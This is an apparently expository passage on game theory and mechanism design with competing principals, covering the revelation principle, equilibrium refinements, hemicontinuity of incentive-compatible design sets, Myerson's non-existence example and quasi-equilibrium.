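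This lets us find the most that communication can achieve in Aumann's game, where the mediator's lottery gave each player 3.33. The players get 4 each when player 1 chooses y and player 2 chooses x, written (y, x). Player 1 obeys the message "y" only if (y, y) is at least as likely as (y, x), and player 2 obeys "x" only if (x, x) is at least as likely as (y, x). So (y, x) can have a probability of at most one third. The two payoffs add up to 8 at (y, x), 6 at (x, x) and (y, y), and 0 at (x, y), so their total is at most 6⅔ on average. No system of private messages can therefore give both players more than 3.33. Myerson reaches the same bound by a more general method.

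If the agents do have private information, the principal can collect reports as well as send messages, and the equilibria are called communication equilibria, a concept Forges and Myerson developed in 1986. Here too, it is enough to consider mechanisms in which agents report their types and receive recommendations. Forges and colleagues show that information design, which means deciding what to reveal to people who will then act on it, is another special case. In this case, one agent represents nature. That agent knows the facts, takes no action and doesn't care about the outcome.

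### Unwanted equilibria

Replacing a general mechanism with a direct one can introduce bad equilibria that the original did not have.

An example in Whitmeyer (2026), *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, has one principal and two agents, each of type 0 or 1. The principal asks for their types and implements whatever pair they report. If one agent lies and the other tells the truth, both lose 1. If both lie or both tell the truth, they lose nothing. Telling the truth together is an equilibrium, but so is lying together, which is worse for the principal. Whitmeyer then gives each agent a third message, C. Sending C is better for an agent than lying, whatever the other agent does, and once neither agent lies, telling the truth is better than sending C. Truth is then the only equilibrium. A direct mechanism can't reproduce this because it has only as many reports as types.

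Whitmeyer proves that the revelation principle holds in all environments only if the principal assumes that the agents will play the equilibrium it prefers. A more cautious principal may do better with an indirect mechanism. Payments can largely remove this problem when types are independent, each agent cares only about its own type, and payoffs are additive in money. A direct mechanism then exists whose only equilibrium is truthful and gives the principal almost the same payoff as the equilibrium it wanted. The choice of equilibrium matters again when several principals choose their mechanisms as moves in a game.

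### Threats that no agent would carry out

Nash equilibrium also does not restrict what an agent would do in situations that never arise in equilibrium. An agent is sequentially rational if its action is optimal in every situation it could face, given its beliefs there. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which agents are sequentially rational and their beliefs follow Bayes' rule, except after events that had probability zero, where the rule does not apply.

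Forges and colleagues adapt an example from Gerardi and Myerson in which this difference matters. The rivals play no part in it. Agent 1 has type α<sub>1</sub> or β<sub>1</sub> and chooses action a, b or c. Agent 2 has type α<sub>2</sub> or β<sub>2</sub> and takes no action. Three combinations of types are equally likely, and the fourth, β<sub>1</sub> with β<sub>2</sub>, never occurs. Each cell gives agent 1's payoff followed by agent 2's:

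| Types | Probability | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α<sub>1</sub>, α<sub>2</sub> | 1/3 | 1, 0 | -1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| α<sub>1</sub>, β<sub>2</sub> | 1/3 | 0, 0 | -1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| β<sub>1</sub>, α<sub>2</sub> | 1/3 | -1, -1 | 1, 1 | -1, 1 |
| β<sub>1</sub>, β<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The principal's payoff is the same as agent 1's, so it can get at most 1. To get that, it has to recommend a in the first row, c in the second and b in the third. Its recommendation in the fourth row doesn't directly affect its payoff, but it does affect whether agent 2 is honest.

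When agent 2 has type α<sub>2</sub>, it thinks agent 1 is equally likely to be α<sub>1</sub> or β<sub>1</sub>. If it is honest, it gets 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, or 0.5 on average. If it claims to be β<sub>2</sub>, it gets 2 when agent 1 is α<sub>1</sub>, because the principal then recommends c. When agent 1 is β<sub>1</sub>, the lie leads to reports of β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub>, two types that never occur together. If the principal recommends b or c after these reports, agent 2 gets 1, so lying gives it 1.5 on average. If the principal recommends a, agent 2 gets -1, so lying gives it 0.5 on average, no more than honesty. The only incentive-compatible mechanism that gives the principal a payoff of 1 therefore recommends a after these reports.

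But an agent 1 of type β<sub>1</sub> gets more from b than from a, whichever type agent 2 has. Obeying a recommendation to play a is consistent with Nash equilibrium only because type β<sub>1</sub> never receives that recommendation if agent 2 is honest. If agent 1 is sequentially rational, it plays b when told to play a, and agent 2's lie becomes profitable.

No other general mechanism would help. Gerardi and Myerson argue that type β<sub>1</sub> will play b after any message, so agent 2's report can affect only what type α<sub>1</sub> does. Type α<sub>1</sub> never plays b, and both types of agent 2 want it to play c. If one type of agent 2 could get c with a higher probability, the other would imitate it, so the probability of c must be the same for both. The principal's expected payoff is then 2/3, the same as without communication.

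In this example, every outcome of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium still has an equivalent direct mechanism. The other half of the equality, which looked immediate, fails because F<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>-j</sub>) contains a mechanism with an outcome that sequentially rational agents would never produce.

The simulation half can also fail under sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept in which agents must attribute any unexpected event to small mistakes by other agents. In a second example by Gerardi and Myerson, the principal has to recommend a or b with equal probability after an impossible combination of reports. Agent 1 will play a only if it believes that agent 2 has a particular type with probability between 2/3 and 8/9, and b only if that probability is between 1/9 and 1/3. In a direct mechanism, both recommendations follow the same mistaken report, so agent 1's belief is the same after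 each and it disobeys at least one of them. The principal can solve this by giving agent 2 two extra reports that it never sends in equilibrium, one leading to a and the other to b. If different types of agent 2 tend to send each one by mistake, agent 1's belief can be 3/4 after a and 1/4 after b.

### When every combination of types is possible

Forges and colleagues prove that the whole equality holds for perfect Bayesian equilibrium if every combination of types within the team has positive probability (full support) or if the team's agents take no private actions.

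Under full support, every recommendation that an honest agent with honest teammates can receive has positive probability, because any teammthe reports that lead to it are the honest reports of types that occur with positive probability. The agent can therefore use Bayes' rule. If disobeying were better after that recommendation, planning to disobey would raise the agent's expected payoff from the start, and the mechanism would not be incentive compatible. An agent that has lied can take whatever action is then best for it. Without private actions, the argument is shorter, since agents do nothing after they report and have no threats to carry out.

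The principal in the example could not get a payoff of 1 under full support. Suppose the combination of β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub> had a probability of one in a million. Type β<sub>1</sub> would then sometimes hear "a" in equilibrium and would gain by disobeying, so the mechanism would no longer be incentive compatible. The principal's best payoff would drop from 1 to about 2/3.

The condition concerns only the types inside the team. Two retailers in different teams could have costs that always match without causing a problem. A team with a single agent is also safe, even if the agent takes private actions, because there is no teammate for threats to deter from lying. This covers the retail and large-order examples.

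Inside a larger team, full support often fails. Two salespeople who have both seen the same customer's order book cannot honestly disagree about it, so type combinations in which they disagree have probability zero. The principal can still punish contradictory reports, for instance by cancelling both bonuses, because it has committed to its decision. But it can't rely on one salesperson to punish the other by doing something that hurts them both.

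For such teams, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) show how to find what the principal can achieve in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*. They study games that may last several rounds and call an action codominated if no belief could justify it, given that the other agents will avoid such actions too. The outcomes that some communication system can produce in sequential equilibrium are those of truthful and obedient Nash equilibria in which nobody ever takes a codominated action. In their model, the mechanism may make small mistakes, and the communication system may need more messages than a direct mechanism has. In a one-round game, the principal can add this restriction on actions to its linear programme by setting the probability of recommending any codominated action to zero. In the example, that rules out recommending a to type β<sub>1</sub>, and the programme returns 2/3.

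## How rivals' mechanisms change the set of usable designs

When a rival changes its mechanism, the set F<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>-j</sub>) may grow or shrink. We can follow these changes by treating F<sub>j</sub> as a correspondence, which is a map that assigns a set of designs to each choice of rivals' mechanisms.

### The supplier's designs

In the large-order example, a small order is worth 1 to both types. A large order is worth -1 to the low type and 3 - 4q to the high type, where q is the probability the high type assigns to the rival being aggressive. Let a be the probability of a large order after the report "high" and b the probability after the report "low".

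A low type gets 1 - 2b from honesty and 1 - 2a from claiming to be high, so it is honest if a ≥ b. A high type gets 1 + (2 - 4q)a from honesty and 1 + (2 - 4q)b from lying, so it is honest if

(2 - 4q)(a - b) ≥ 0.

When q is below 1/2, the high type is honest only if a ≥ b, which is also the low type's condition. At q = 1/2, the high type values both orders equally and has no reason to lie, whatever a and b are. When q is above 1/2, the high type is honest only if a ≤ b, so both types are honest only if a = b.

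| Value of q | Designs the supplier can use |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/2 | All with a ≥ b |
| Above 1/2 | Only those with a = b |

The first set, plotted with a and b on the axes, is a triangle covering half of the unit square, and the second is only the diagonal. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 removes none of the supplier's usable designs, but raising it to 0.51 removes every design that uses the agent's information, because both types then prefer small orders and will send whichever report makes a small order more likely.

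With the profits and equally likely types of the linear programme, the supplier's expected profit is 2 + 4a - b. With q at 1/2 or below, it earns 6 by sending large orders to high types only. Above 1/2, the best it can do is to send everyone a large order and earn 5. (The agent in this example has no right to refuse.)

### Payoffs and correlated types

Rivals' mechanisms affect an agent's incentives through the agent's payoff and, if types are correlated across teams, through what the agent can infer from its own type about the rivals' decisions.

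To compare the channels, suppose the rival is aggressive with probability h after its agent reports "high" and l after "low", and each agent is a high type with probability 1/4. If the types are independent, q is h/4 + 3l/4, and the supplier can use its agent's reports as long as h + 3l ≤ 2. In the earlier example of correlated types, a high type believed with probability 3/4 that the rival's agent was also a high type, so q is 3h/4 + l/4 and the condition becomes 3h + l ≤ 2. If the rival is aggressive exactly when its agent reports "high" (h = 1, l = 0), the supplier can therefore use its agent's reports when types are independent but not in the correlated example.

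With correlated types, this rival could enlarge the supplier's set of usable designs without becoming less aggressive overall. If it were aggressive a quarter of the time regardless of its agent's report, q would fall from 3/4 to 1/4, and the supplier could again send large orders to high types only.

Correlation has this effect only if the rivals' decisions also enter the agents' payoffs. The modified payoff v<sub>i</sub> multiplies u<sub>i</sub> by the probabilities of the rivals' decisions. These probabilities add up to one, so they drop out if u<sub>i</sub> does not depend on those decisions. The agent may still care about the rivals' types, but changing the rivals' mechanisms does not change v<sub>i</sub>.

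### Properties that always hold

When there are finitely many types and actions, F<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>-j</sub>) is non-empty, convex and compact for every m<sub>-j</sub>. It is non-empty because the principal can fix its decision and send no messages. The team's agents then play a finite Bayesian game with the payoffs v<sub>i</sub>. This game has an equilibrium by Nash's existence theorem, possibly with agents randomising, and its outcome belongs to F<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>-j</sub>) by the revelation principle.

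The set is convex because the principal can secretly toss a coin to choose between two incentive-compatible designs. An agent's gain from any deviation is then the average of its gains under the two designs, neither of which is positive. The set is also compact, meaning that it is bounded and contains its own limits. It is bounded because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. It contains its limits because the constraints require honesty to be at least as good as lying, which remains true in the limit.

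F<sub>j</sub> is also closed under limits when the rivals' mechanisms change. Suppose the rivals' mechanisms converge to m<sub>-j</sub> while team j's designs, each incentive compatible against the rivals' mechanisms at that step, converge to m<sub>j</sub>. Expected payoffs are sums of products of probabilities, so they converge too, and m<sub>j</sub> is incentive compatible given m<sub>-j</sub>. For compact sets like these, this property is equivalent to upper hemicontinuity. The set can still grow suddenly at a limit, as the supplier's does when q falls to 1/2, but a design that is usable all the way to the limit remains usable there.

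### Designs that vanish after a small change

Lower hemicontinuity rules out sudden losses of usable designs when the rivals' mechanisms move away from a given point. Bongarti and Hintermüller (2025), in *Structure versus regularity of set-valued maps in convex generalized Nash equilibrium problems*, define it using sequences. Applied to teams, their definition says that F<sub>j</sub> is lower hemicontinuous at m<sub>-j</sub> if, for every design m<sub>j</sub> in F<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>-j</sub>) and every sequence of rivals' mechanisms converging to m<sub>-j</sub>, team j has a sequence of designs that converges to m<sub>j</sub>, each incentive compatible against the corresponding rivals' mechanisms.

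The supplier's correspondence fails this test at q = 1/2. The design a = 1, b = 0 is usable there. But if q is 0.51, 0.501 or 0.5001, the supplier can use only designs with a = b, and the nearest of these sends a large order half the time after either report. Moving q closer to 1/2 does not bring the usable designs any closer to a = 1, b = 0.

At q = 0.4, the same design would have been safe from small changes in q. The high type gets 1.4 from honesty and 1 from lying, and q has to rise by 0.1 before that advantage disappears. More generally, a design that satisfies every constraint strictly remains usable after any sufficiently small change in the rivals' mechanisms, because expected payoffs vary continuously with those mechanisms and the list of constraints is finite. A binding constraint, meaning one that holds with equality, leaves no margin, but some binding constraints are harmless.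 For example, a design with a = b leaves the agent indifferent about what to report, yet the supplier can use it at every q.

A principal can often create a margin in its constraints by mixing designs. If m<sub>j</sub> has a binding constraint but another design, s, satisfies every constraint strictly, the principal can use m<sub>j</sub> with probability 0.99 and s with 0.01. Since the constraints are linear, the mixture satisfies all of them strictly, and it still satisfies them after small changes in the rivals' mechanisms. Putting less weight on s brings the mixture as close to m<sub>j</sub> as we like, so F<sub>j</sub> is lower hemicontinuous wherever such a design s exists. The supplier has no such design at q = 1/2, because no choice of a and b makes honesty strictly better for a high type that is indifferent between the two orders.

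The supplier would have such a design if it could also send nothing, as in the linear programme. At q = 1/2, it could send a large order after "high" and, after "low", either a small order or nothing with equal probability. The high type would get 1 from reporting honestly and 0.5 from lying, and the low type would get 0.5 from reporting honestly and -1 from lying. The supplier's best profit would then decline gradually as q rose above 1/2. At q = 0.51, it could earn 5.96 by sending low types a small order with probability 0.96 and nothing otherwise, compared with the 5 it earns with only two sizes of order.

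### Principals in a generalised game

In a generalised game, each player's available choices depend on what the others choose. Gérard Debreu introduced the idea in 1952 in *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (Debreu, 2013). Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem*, illustrate it with a supermarket shopper who has to stay within a budget. What the shopper can afford depends on the wage an employer pays and on prices, which depend in turn on supply and demand. Debreu defines an equilibrium as a situation in which every player takes a permitted action and has no incentive to switch to another permitted action.

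For principals, the permitted set is F<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>-j</sub>). A profile of mechanisms m\* is a principals' equilibrium, as Myerson defined it, if every principal j satisfies two conditions:

- m<sub>j</sub>\* belongs to F<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>-j</sub>\*).
- No other design in F<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>-j</sub>\*) gives principal j a higher expected payoff.

A principal considering a new design has to check only its own agents' incentives, since agents in other teams would not see the change. The principal also assumes that its agents will be truthful and obedient whenever that is an equilibrium. Attar, Campioni and Piaser (2022) question this assumption in *Equilibrium (non-)Existence in Games with Competing Principals*.

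Debreu's theorem guarantees an equilibrium if each player's full set of strategies is compact and convex and the following conditions also hold. Payoffs must be continuous, and a mixture of two of a player's own strategies must never be worse for that player than the worse of the two. The permitted sets must be non-empty and convex, and they must vary both upper and lower hemicontinuously. Principals' payoffs are linear in their own mechanisms, so with finitely many types and actions, these conditions all hold except, in some cases, lower hemicontinuity. Myerson identified this gap in 1982, in a passage that Attar and colleagues quote.

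Equilibria can exist even when each player's permitted set depends on its rivals' choices. Bongarti and Hintermüller describe two firms that share a limited capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price is $20 minus total sales, each unit costs $2, and the firms can sell at most 10 units between them. Without the limit, each would sell 6 units. With it, any division of the 10 units that gives each firm at least 2 is an equilibrium. If firm 2 sells a hundredth of a unit more, firm 1's maximum falls by the same amount, so firm 1's permitted set shrinks smoothly.

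### Two teams without an equilibrium

Forges and colleagues give a minimal example in which a permitted set shrinks abruptly. Each team has one agent with no private information and two private actions, and the principals can only make recommendations. We can call the actions "enter" and "stay out". Each principal gets 1 if its own agent enters and 0 otherwise. The agents' payoffs, with agent 1's first, are:

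| | Agent 2 enters | Agent 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 enters | -1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 stays out | 0, -1 | 0, 0 |

Agent 1 loses by entering if agent 2 also enters, and agent 2 loses by entering if agent 1 does not. The probabilities e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub> with which the two principals recommend entering completely describe their mechanisms.

When principal 1 recommends entering, agent 1 expects a payoff of -e<sub>2</sub> from obeying and 0 from staying out. If e<sub>2</sub> is zero, the agent is willing to obey, and principal 1 can use any e<sub>1</sub> from 0 to 1. If e<sub>2</sub> is positive, however small, the agent will refuse to enter, and principal 1 can use only e<sub>1</sub> = 0. Principal 2, by contrast, can use any e<sub>2</sub> if e<sub>1</sub> = 1, but only e<sub>2</sub> = 0 if e<sub>1</sub> is lower.

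No principals' equilibrium exists. If e<sub>2</sub> = 0, principal 1 does best with e<sub>1</sub> = 1. Principal 2 can then get its agent to enter for certain, so e<sub>2</sub> = 0 is not its best choice. If e<sub>2</sub> is positive, principal 1 has to choose e<sub>1</sub> = 0, but agent 2 will not enter alone, so a positive e<sub>2</sub> is not incentive compatible. Myerson's original example of non-existence, in which the agents do have private information, involves the same kind of sudden loss of incentive-compatible choices.

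Randomising can restore equilibrium in a finite game, but not here, because the mechanisms already include every lottery. If principals drew their mechanisms at random in equilibrium, each could replace its draw with the average mechanism, which would be incentive compatible by convexity and give the same expected payoff. The averages would then form an equilibrium without random draws, which we have just ruled out.

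### Where the existence proof breaks down

The example has no equilibrium, but it has many pairs of mechanisms that are incentive compatible given each other, namely those with e<sub>2</sub> = 0 and any value of e<sub>1</sub>. Forges and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that every finite problem with two teams has at least one such pair. By this theorem, a correspondence from a compact convex set into itself has a point that belongs to its own image if its values are non-empty, convex and compact and it is closed under limits. The correspondence that maps each pair (m<sub>1</sub>, m<sub>2</sub>) to the set F<sub>1</sub>(m<sub>2</sub>) × F<sub>2</sub>(m<sub>1</sub>) meets these conditions. In a pair that belongs to its own image, each mechanism is incentive compatible given the other.

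To prove that an equilibrium exists, we would need to apply the theorem to the principals' best designs instead, but a limit of best designs may not itself be best. Suppose m<sub>j</sub> is the limit of designs that were best against a sequence of rivals' mechanisms, and some other design in F<sub>j</sub> is better than m<sub>j</sub> at the limit. Dasgupta and Maskin explain how Debreu derives a contradiction from lower hemicontinuity, which implies that designs close to the better one were available earlier in the sequence. Since payoffs are continuous, these designs would eventually have beaten the ones that were supposed to be best.

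In the two-action example, no such designs are available. As e<sub>2</sub> falls towards zero but stays positive, e<sub>1</sub> = 0 is principal 1's only choice, and therefore its best. At e<sub>2</sub> = 0, the best choice jumps to e<sub>1</sub> = 1.

Without the condition, an equilibrium may not exist. Tóbiás (2022), in *Equilibrium non-existence in generalized games*, constructs a simple game that has no equilibrium even though it satisfies the usual convexity, compactness, continuity and concavity assumptions. Bongarti and Hintermüller show that the condition can sometimes be replaced by requiring the permitted-set correspondence to have a convex graph. The graph consists of all compatible combinations of a player's own choice and its rivals' choices. The shared-capacity game meets this requirement, but incentive constraints often violate it because they multiply one team's probabilities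 by another's. In the two-action example, team 1's constraint holds at (e<sub>1</sub>, e<sub>2</sub>) = (1, 0) and at (0, 1), but not at the midpoint, where both probabilities are one half.

### When the set stays the same

The difficulty disappears if agents' payoffs do not depend on what other teams do. Forges and colleagues call such teams orthogonal. The rivals' mechanisms then drop out of every incentive constraint, so F<sub>j</sub> is constant. The principals play an ordinary game with fixed, compact and convex strategy sets and payoffs linear in each principal's own mechanism, so Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium. F<sub>j</sub> can also be constant when a rival's behaviour does affect agents' payoffs. The supplier's set, for example, is constant if the rival cannot raise q above 1/2.

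The principals' payoffs may still depend on one another. Suppose each of two manufacturers sells its own product and employs a plant manager. Each manager privately knows the plant's costs and cares only about those costs, the plant's output and their own pay. If manufacturer 2 increases its output, manufacturer 1 gets a lower price and may want a different contract, but the set of contracts under which its manager will be honest does not change. The retailers in the earlier example, by contrast, bear the fall in price themselves.

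## Myerson's example in which no equilibrium exists

In Myerson's original 1982 example, the agents have private information but take no actions, whereas in the two-action example they had hidden actions but nothing to report. Neither principal's payoff depends on the other team. The teams interact only because one team's decision changes what the other team's agent wants to report, and this alone is enough to rule out an equilibrium.

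### Two types and three decisions

There are two teams, each with one principal and one agent. Each agent is type α or type β with equal probability, independently of the other. Each principal chooses A, B or C for its own team. Decision A suits type α, B suits type β, and C is a safe choice that is equally good for the principal in both cases. Each cell gives the agent's payoff followed by the principal's:

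| Decision | Type α | Type β |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 6 | z, 0 |
| B | z, 0 | 1, 6 |
| C | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |

The number z, which is what an agent gets from a decision that does not suit its type, depends on the other team:

| | Other team chooses A or B | Other team chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| z for agent 1 | 2 | 1 |
| z for agent 2 | 1 | 2 |

A principal that could see its agent's type would always earn 6 by choosing A for type α and B for type β, a design called full separation. If z is 1, the agent has no reason to lie about its type, because it gets 1 from either A or B. If z is 2, a type α agent prefers B and can get it by claiming to be type β.

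An agent reports before it knows the other team's decision, so its choice depends on the expected value of z. For agent 1, this is 1 plus the probability that team 2 chooses A or B. For agent 2, it is 1 plus the probability that team 1 chooses C. Agent 1's expected z is 1 only if team 2 always chooses C, and agent 2's is 1 only if team 1 never chooses C.

### What each principal can achieve

Let m(A | α) be the probability that a principal chooses A after the report "α", and define the other probabilities in the same way. From here on, z stands for its expected value. The agent is honest if

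m(A | α) + z m(B | α) ≥ m(A | β) + z m(B | β) (type α),

z m(A | β) + m(B | β) ≥ z m(A | α) + m(B | α) (type β).

C does not appear because it gives the agent nothing. Attar and colleagues add the two constraints together for the case z = 2, and the same step works for any z. Let X = m(A | α) + m(B | β) be the summed probability of decisions that match the agent's type, and let Y = m(B | α) + m(A | β) be the summed probability of decisions that do not. The sum of the constraints is X + zY ≥ Y + zX, or

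(z - 1)(X - Y) ≤ 0.

Compared with C, a matching decision earns the principal 1 more and a mismatched decision earns it 5 less. Since each type has probability one half, the principal's expected payoff is

5 + (X - 5Y)/2.

If z = 1, the summed constraint holds for any X and Y. The two separate constraints still require the principal to choose C equally often after both reports, because both types would otherwise send whichever report made C less likely. Full separation never uses C, so it meets this requirement. It has X = 2 and Y = 0, which gives the principal 6, the most it can get.

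If z is above 1, the summed constraint requires X ≤ Y. Then X - 5Y is at most -4Y, so the principal cannot earn more than 5, and it earns 5 only if X and Y are both zero. Always choosing C is therefore its only optimal design. Other designs are still incentive compatible but earn the principal less. Ignoring the report and tossing a coin between A and B would earn it 3, and giving each type the decision that does not suit it would earn it nothing.

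Principal 1's best payoff drops from 6 to 5 if agent 1's expected z is even slightly above 1. For example, if team 2 chooses A or B one time in a thousand, expected z is 1.001, and agent 1 could gain 0.001 by lying under full separation. Principal 1 cannot prevent this by mixing in a design that makes honesty strictly better, because no such design exists at z = 1. At that value, both types like A and B equally and dislike C, so if one type strictly prefers a particular report, the other does too.

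Payments to the agent would not make full separation possible either. Suppose the principal added a payment that depended on the report, and that both types valued money equally. Each payment would appear on the left of one type's constraint and on the right of the other's, so both payments would cancel when we added the constraints, leaving X ≤ Y as before.

### The cycle of best replies

Each principal thus has only two designs that can ever be a best reply, full separation and always choosing C. Roberson (2026), in *Existence of Equilibrium Mechanisms in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems with Interacting Teams*, describes the cycle that results:

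1. If team 2 always chooses C, agent 1 is willing to be honest, and principal 1 separates.
2. Team 1 now never chooses C, so agent 2 is willing to be honest too, and principal 2 also separates.
3. Team 2 now chooses A or B, so agent 1 would lie under full separation, and principal 1 switches to always choosing C.
4. Agent 2 would now lie as well, so principal 2 goes back to always choosing C, and the cycle starts again.

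The cycle passes through all four combinations of the two designs, and in each, one principal wants to switch. No other combination can be an equilibrium, because no other design is ever a best reply.

The principals are in a similar position to the players in matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Matching pennies has an equilibrium in which both players randomise. A player's advantage from playing heads changes gradually with the probability that the opponent plays heads, and it is zero when that probability is one half, so the player is then willing to randomise. Principal 1, however, is never indifferent between full separation and always choosing C. It strictly prefers full separation if team 2 always chooses C, and it strictly prefers always choosing C if team 2 chooses A or B with any positive probability.

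As in the two-action example, letting principals draw whole mechanisms at random does not help. Each principal has exactly one best mechanism for any given overall probabilities of the other team's decisions, so it would have to draw that one every time.

The result does not depend on the agents being exactly indifferent when z is 1. Suppose the lower value of z were 0.75. If team 2 always chose C, agent 1 would strictly prefer the decision that suited its type, and principal 1 could separate the types as long as team 2 chose A or B with probability at most 1/5. But each principal would still have a single best reply to anything the other did, and the best replies would follow the same cycle.

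### Quasi-equilibrium

Myerson's solution was to weaken the definition of equilibrium. In a quasi-equilibrium, a principal may have a better design available, provided that arbitrarily small changes in the rivals' mechanisms would make it unusable. More precisely, a profile of mechanisms m is a quasi-equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- Each m<sub>j</sub> belongs to F<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>-j</sub>), so every agent is willing to be truthful and obedient.
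- There is a sequence of profiles m<sup>1</sup>, m<sup>2</sup>, ... that converges to m and leaves the principals with nothing to gain in the limit. That is, any amount by which principal j's best payoff from designs in F<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>-j</sub><sup>t</sup>) exceeds its payoff in m shrinks to zero as t grows.

Myerson's example has a quasi-equilibrium in which both teams always choose C. Reports have no effect, so the agents have no reason to lie. For the sequence, let team 1 always choose C, and let team 2 choose A with probability 1/t and C otherwise, whatever its agent reports. Agent 1's expected z is 1 + 1/t, so principal 1 cannot earn more than 5 for any t. Agent 2's expected z is 2, so principal 2 cannot earn more than 5 either. As t grows, team 2's mechanism converges to always choosing C.

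At the limit itself, however, principal 1 can separate and earn 6. The pair is therefore a quasi-equilibrium but not a principals' equilibrium.

Every principals' equilibrium is also a quasi-equilibrium, because the sequence can simply repeat the equilibrium. Forges and colleagues point out that the two concepts coincide when there is only one principal. They also coincide at any profile where all the correspondences F<sub>j</sub> are lower hemicontinuous, because any better design would then have close substitutes usable against the rivals' nearby designs.

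In their written definition, Forges and colleagues require every profile in the sequence to be incentive compatible. The sequence above meets this requirement, but the sequence they use for their own two-action example does not. They treat both agents staying out as a quasi-equilibrium and support it by letting principal 2 recommend entering with probability 1/t. Agent 2 would refuse that recommendation while agent 1 stayed out. The definition given here omits the requirement, but the profiles in the sequence are still almost incentive compatible, because agents' possible gains from deviating vary continuously and are zero in the limit.

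Myerson's example has other quasi-equilibria. In one, team 1 separates fully and team 2 always chooses C. Principal 1 earns 6 and cannot improve on that. Principal 2 earns 5 and could earn 6 by separating too, but agent 2 would then start to lie if team 1 chose C with probability 1/t. Roberson finds another quasi-equilibrium as a limit of equilibria in which the agents' constraints are slightly relaxed. In it, team 1 separates half the time and chooses C otherwise. As long as team 2 always chooses C, team 1 can separate with any probability from 0 to 1, so principal 1's payoff in a quasi-equilibrium can be anything from 5 to 6.

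### Why a quasi-equilibrium always exists

Myerson proved that every problem with finitely many types and actions has at least one quasi-equilibrium. He begins the proof by relaxing the agents' constraints: he fixes a small tolerance ε and lets each principal use any design under which no type of any agent can gain more than ε by lying or disobeying.

Each principal always has an exactly incentive-compatible design, which satisfies the relaxed constraints strictly because of the tolerance. As before, mixing in a little of this design creates a margin, so the relaxed sets do not shrink suddenly when the rivals' mechanisms change. The relaxed correspondence is therefore lower hemicontinuous, and Debreu's theorem gives a profile m<sup>ε</sup> in which every principal chooses its best design from its relaxed set.

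The second half of the proof takes ε to zero. The set of all profiles is compact, so some sequence of these relaxed equilibria converges to a profile m. No agent can gain more than the corresponding ε at any equilibrium in the sequence, so no agent can gain anything at m, and m is exactly incentive compatible.

The principals also cannot do better against the nearby profiles. Any design that is exactly incentive compatible against m<sub>-j</sub><sup>ε</sup> is also in principal j's relaxed set, so it cannot give principal j a higher payoff than the one principal j chose. The payoff from the chosen design converges to principal j's payoff in m, as the second condition requires.

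The argument does not show that m is a principals' equilibrium. A design that is incentive compatible against m<sub>-j</sub> may violate even the relaxed constraints at every point in the sequence. In Myerson's example, full separation lets agent 1 gain an amount equal to the probability that team 2 chooses A or B. This probability can stay above ε as both fall to zero, and principal 1 can then use full separation only at the limit.

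### Is it reasonable to pass up a fragile gain?

In a quasi-equilibrium, the agents' constraints hold exactly, so only the principals can have an incentive to deviate, and that incentive need not be small. When both teams always choose C, principal 1 could raise its payoff from 5 to 6 by deviating, and this gain stays the same size as the profiles in the sequence approach the limit.

A cautious principal might still decline full separation, because it depends on agent 1 telling the truth when it would do just as well by lying. If agent 1 suspects even a tiny chance that team 2 will choose A or B, it will lie whichever type it is, and principal 1 will earn nothing. Always choosing C earns 5 for certain, so separating is worthwhile only if the probability that agent 1 lies is below 1/6. Attar and colleagues also give some support for choosing C, since they find a perfect Bayesian equilibrium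 of the full game between principals and agents in which both teams always do so.

This defence conflicts with the assumption that agents in an equilibrium have correct expectations. If team 2 always chooses C, agent 1 knows this and has no reason to suspect otherwise. Nothing in the model explains why team 2 would ever choose A instead, and choosing A regardless of its agent's report would lower principal 2's payoff from 5 to 3.

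The definition also inconsistently rules out a fragile design as a deviation for one principal while allowing it as the other's equilibrium choice. In the quasi-equilibrium where team 1 separates and team 2 always chooses C, separating does not count as a deviation for principal 2, because agent 2 would lie if team 1 occasionally chose C. But principal 1 is already using full separation, and agent 1 would lie just as readily if team 2 occasionally chose A or B. This can happen because the definition requires only one suitable sequence, and we can choose one in which only team 1 makes mistakes.

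Small changes in the agents' payoffs also affect how plausible it is that both teams always choose C. If the lower value of z were 1.01, full separation would never be incentive compatible, and always choosing C would be an ordinary principals' equilibrium. If it were 0.99, principal 1 could separate even if team 2 chose A or B almost 1% of the time, so the gain would no longer be fragile, and both teams always choosing C would not even be a quasi-equilibrium.

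When the lower value is 0.75, there is a quasi-equilibrium in which team 1 separates with probability 4/5, team 2 separates with probability 1/5, and each otherwise chooses C. Each team's probabilities make the other team's agent indifferent between honesty and lying, much as each player in matching pennies keeps the other indifferent. Unlike those players, either principal could gain by changing its strategy, since separating fully while the other's mechanism stayed the same would raise principal 1's payoff from 5.8 to 6 and principal 2's from 5.2 to 6.

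## Restoring equilibrium by relaxing the constraints or adding structure

In a quasi-equilibrium, agents must gain nothing by lying, but principals may pass up gains, even large ones. Roberson instead requires principals to take every gain open to them and assumes that agents stay truthful and obedient even if they could do slightly better by lying or disobeying. Such an equilibrium exists in Myerson's example and in many problems with infinitely many types and decisions. Roberson also describes a contest that has an equilibrium without this tolerance.

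### Regret

An agent's regret is the most it could gain, in expectation, by lying, disobeying or both. For each type t of agent i, let U<sub>i</sub>(t) be its expected payoff from truth and obedience. Let D<sub>i</sub>(t) be the highest expected payoff it could get from any report and any plan of action, when everyone else is truthful and obedient. Regret is the average difference between the two:

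R<sub>i</sub>(m<sub>j</sub>, m<sub>-j</sub>) = Σ p(t) × [D<sub>i</sub>(t) - U<sub>i</sub>(t)],

where p(t) is the probability of type t. The agent could always choose truth and obedience, so none of these differences is negative. Regret is therefore zero only if no type can gain, which is exact incentive compatibility.

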